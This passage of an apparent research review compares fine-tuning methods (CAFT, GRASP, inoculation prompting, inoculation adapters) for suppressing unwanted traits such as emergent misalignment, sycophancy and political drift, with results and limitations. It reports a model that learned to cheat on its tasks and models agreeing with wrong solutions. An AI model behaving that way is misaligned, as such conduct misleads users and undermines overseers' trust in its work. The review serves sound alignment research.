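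| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With PCA, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of eight and kept 83% of the model's gain on the task. With SAE features, it kept 88% of the gain but removed less than half of the misaligned answers. These percentages exclude incoherent answers; the ordinary model's figure was 59.1% with them included, and the comparison has no such figure for CAFT.

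*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of ways to learn one trait from data that also contain an unwanted one. Averaged over nine combinations of traits and models, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than methods that add the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. The results varied a lot across combinations, and the confidence intervals were wide.

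### When nobody names the direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues have two objections to CAFT. It requires someone to know what the unwanted concept is, although emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it. It also removes the concept completely during training, even where the model needs it for the task. GRASP tries to avoid both problems:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
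2. Find the output direction u and input direction v that account for the largest part of ΔW (its top singular vectors).
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the start, replacing each gradient matrix G with G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it had already learned along these directions, but fine-tuning can't strengthen its use of them. The method assumes that the spurious feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and more strongly than the task does. A persona might do this, while a varied task such as coding would spread its effect over many directions.

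In two further tests, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues combined these automatically found directions with CAFT's projection. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. In the second, they fine-tuned it on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning, and measured how often it gave right-leaning answers about other political topics.

| Training method | Misaligned answers after medical training | Right-leaning answers after financial training |
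|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 47.3% |
| CAFT's projection | 1.3% | 45.9% |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 39.7% |

Before the financial training, 33.6% of answers were right-leaning, so CAFT's projection removed only about a tenth of the drift, while GRASP removed more than half. Both methods started from the same automatic search, so the difference probably comes mainly from how they intervene. However, every fine-tuned version gave less substantial financial advice than the original model, which scored 1.69 out of 5, compared with 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 for GRASP. There would therefore be little practical reason to train on this dataset.

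Like JTT and EIIL, GRASP relies on an assumption instead of a human choice. If a company fine-tuned a model to adopt its house style, the style might well be the strongest and most consistent signal in the data, and GRASP would then suppress what the company wanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't apply when the assumption fails, and suggest that users inspect the directions and judge whether to remove them.

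### Requesting the unwanted trait

Two groups published a simpler method, *inoculation prompting*, in October 2025. It adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts without changing the training answers, then leaves the request out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on unrelated requests in English. After ordinary fine-tuning, it used both Spanish and capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

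Every training answer had both traits, so the instruction supplied the kind of outside information that Lin and colleagues prove necessary in their Theorem 1.

Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. In a simplified case where the model chooses between Spanish and English, the gradient that pushes it toward Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives Spanish. If the instruction raises p from 1% to 95%, then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and training pushes the model toward Spanish much less.

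They tested this by first teaching a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob", which contains no reference to language, then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest a rough formula for the effect on any trait:

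change in the trait = k · (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces).

Here k is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the model starts with a trait level of 10 out of 100, the training answers have a level of 90, and k = 1. Ordinary training raises the level by 80, to 90. If the training prompts include an instruction that already produces a level of 80, training raises the level without the instruction by only 10, to 20.

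The formula also predicts when the method will damage a wanted trait. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, brief answers with an instruction to be brief, it learned to be playful but picked up almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful kept the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced some of that empathy.

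### Restaurant reviews with a reversed link

Wichers and colleagues also tested a spurious correlation like those in the image experiments. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review followed by tags for the topics it mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

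One instruction was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Given this instruction, the model no longer had to learn the link between ambiance and sentiment from the examples, and could lower the loss further only by using the rest of the review. Averaged over at least ten training runs, the best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst did much better than training normally and adding a warning at test time.

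Describing the correlation in the wording worked better than telling the model to give these reviews higher scores, and "reviews with the ambiance category" worked better than "reviews about ambiance". Stating the exact scores made the results slightly worse.

When the instruction named food or shoe size instead of ambiance, accuracy was much lower than with the correct concept, so adding a sentence about just any correlation isn't enough. In another version, food was the spurious concept and the prompts had no tags, so the model had to infer the topic from the review itself. Inoculation still clearly beat the baselines. But the researchers knew about the correlation and named it correctly, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers have missed it.

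A nearly correct name can also fail. In a third experiment, the training data showed a model praising users and confirming their solutions to maths problems, and these solutions were always correct. Wichers and colleagues wanted to stop the model from agreeing with wrong solutions. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise, but the model kept agreeing with wrong solutions. Most instructions stating that the solution was correct reduced the agreement, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

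Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. How strongly an instruction did this correlated with the final result at 0.90 in the review experiment and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. The check fails if the model doesn't already follow instructions.

### Traits that return under other prompts

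An inoculated model may have learned to show the trait only when its prompt resembles the training instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this *conditionalization* in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt. Both wanted and unwanted traits then weaken when the prompt is removed, which can look like successful inoculation. Rephrasing the instruction across training examples reduced the problem.

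This can't explain all the earlier results. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than relevant ones, and a model that had tied everything to the prompt would not have learned to score reviews. But it is still a good reason to test inoculated models with more than one prompt.

In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 11% to 2%, but the inoculated models' rate rose to 13% under some other prompts. Riché and colleagues found that even the opposite instruction, "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring the unwanted behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to do this if it produces activations similar to those during the inoculated training. Similarity in wording predicted this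 less well, so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by searching for similar phrases. These results cover two behaviours in one family of models.

Suppressing a trait may also leave the model without the behaviour that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* revisits the maths problems with a new version of the test that blocks some shortcuts. Inoculation rarely led the model to reject the user's wrong answer and give the right one. This is consistent with the formula, because training reduces the push toward agreement but provides no examples of disagreement.

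Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) also found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that inoculation can affect responses to unrelated prompts and interfere with the wanted trait. They got better results by changing the context of a small set of training examples that lack the unwanted trait. Someone has to identify those examples, which is similar to supplying a few group labels.

Despite these problems, inoculation has worked outside small experiments. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production training run where a model had learned to cheat on its tasks.

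### Who names the concept

These methods differ in how much someone has to know before training:

| Method | What someone supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | A judgement about each influential feature | After the classifier has learned the task |
| CAFT | A judgement about each candidate direction | Before the protected fine-tuning |
| Inoculation prompting | A written description of the unwanted trait | Before fine-tuning |
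| GRASP | No name, but the assumption that the strongest shared signal is spurious | Before the second fine-tuning |

SHIFT only requires a person to recognise an unwanted concept, such as gender, in a list of features, whereas inoculation prompting requires them to think of the concept, such as ambiance, themselves. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that this limits inoculation prompting when nobody understands the unwanted behaviour in advance. A developer could use SHIFT's first two steps to find the concept and then name it in an instruction, but an SAE may not have a readable feature for it.

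Inoculation prompting also depends on the model showing the unwanted trait when an instruction names it. Models trained to refuse hateful requests don't produce hate speech when an instruction asks for it, so the instruction has little effect on what they learn. Riché and colleagues instead train an *inoculation adapter*, a small set of additional weights, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter and keep its weights fixed while the model learns the main task, then remove it. Adapters suppressed hate speech where inoculation prompting failed. With the simplest version, far fewer prompts could bring a trait back than with inoculation prompting, but the model also retained less of the wanted trait.

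The adapter still has to match the trait. An adapter with random weights did not help, and one trained on an unrelated trait worked much worse than the correct one. But the adapter's training examples could come from a different source than the main training data, so a developer could reuse one adapter for several tasks.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also replaces the description with examples. The method uses about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without, to teach the model a new word for the trait. Developers use that word as the training instruction, then delete it before release so that users can't type it. The method outperformed other forms of inoculation in the paper's tests, but the developers had to know which trait to demonstrate.
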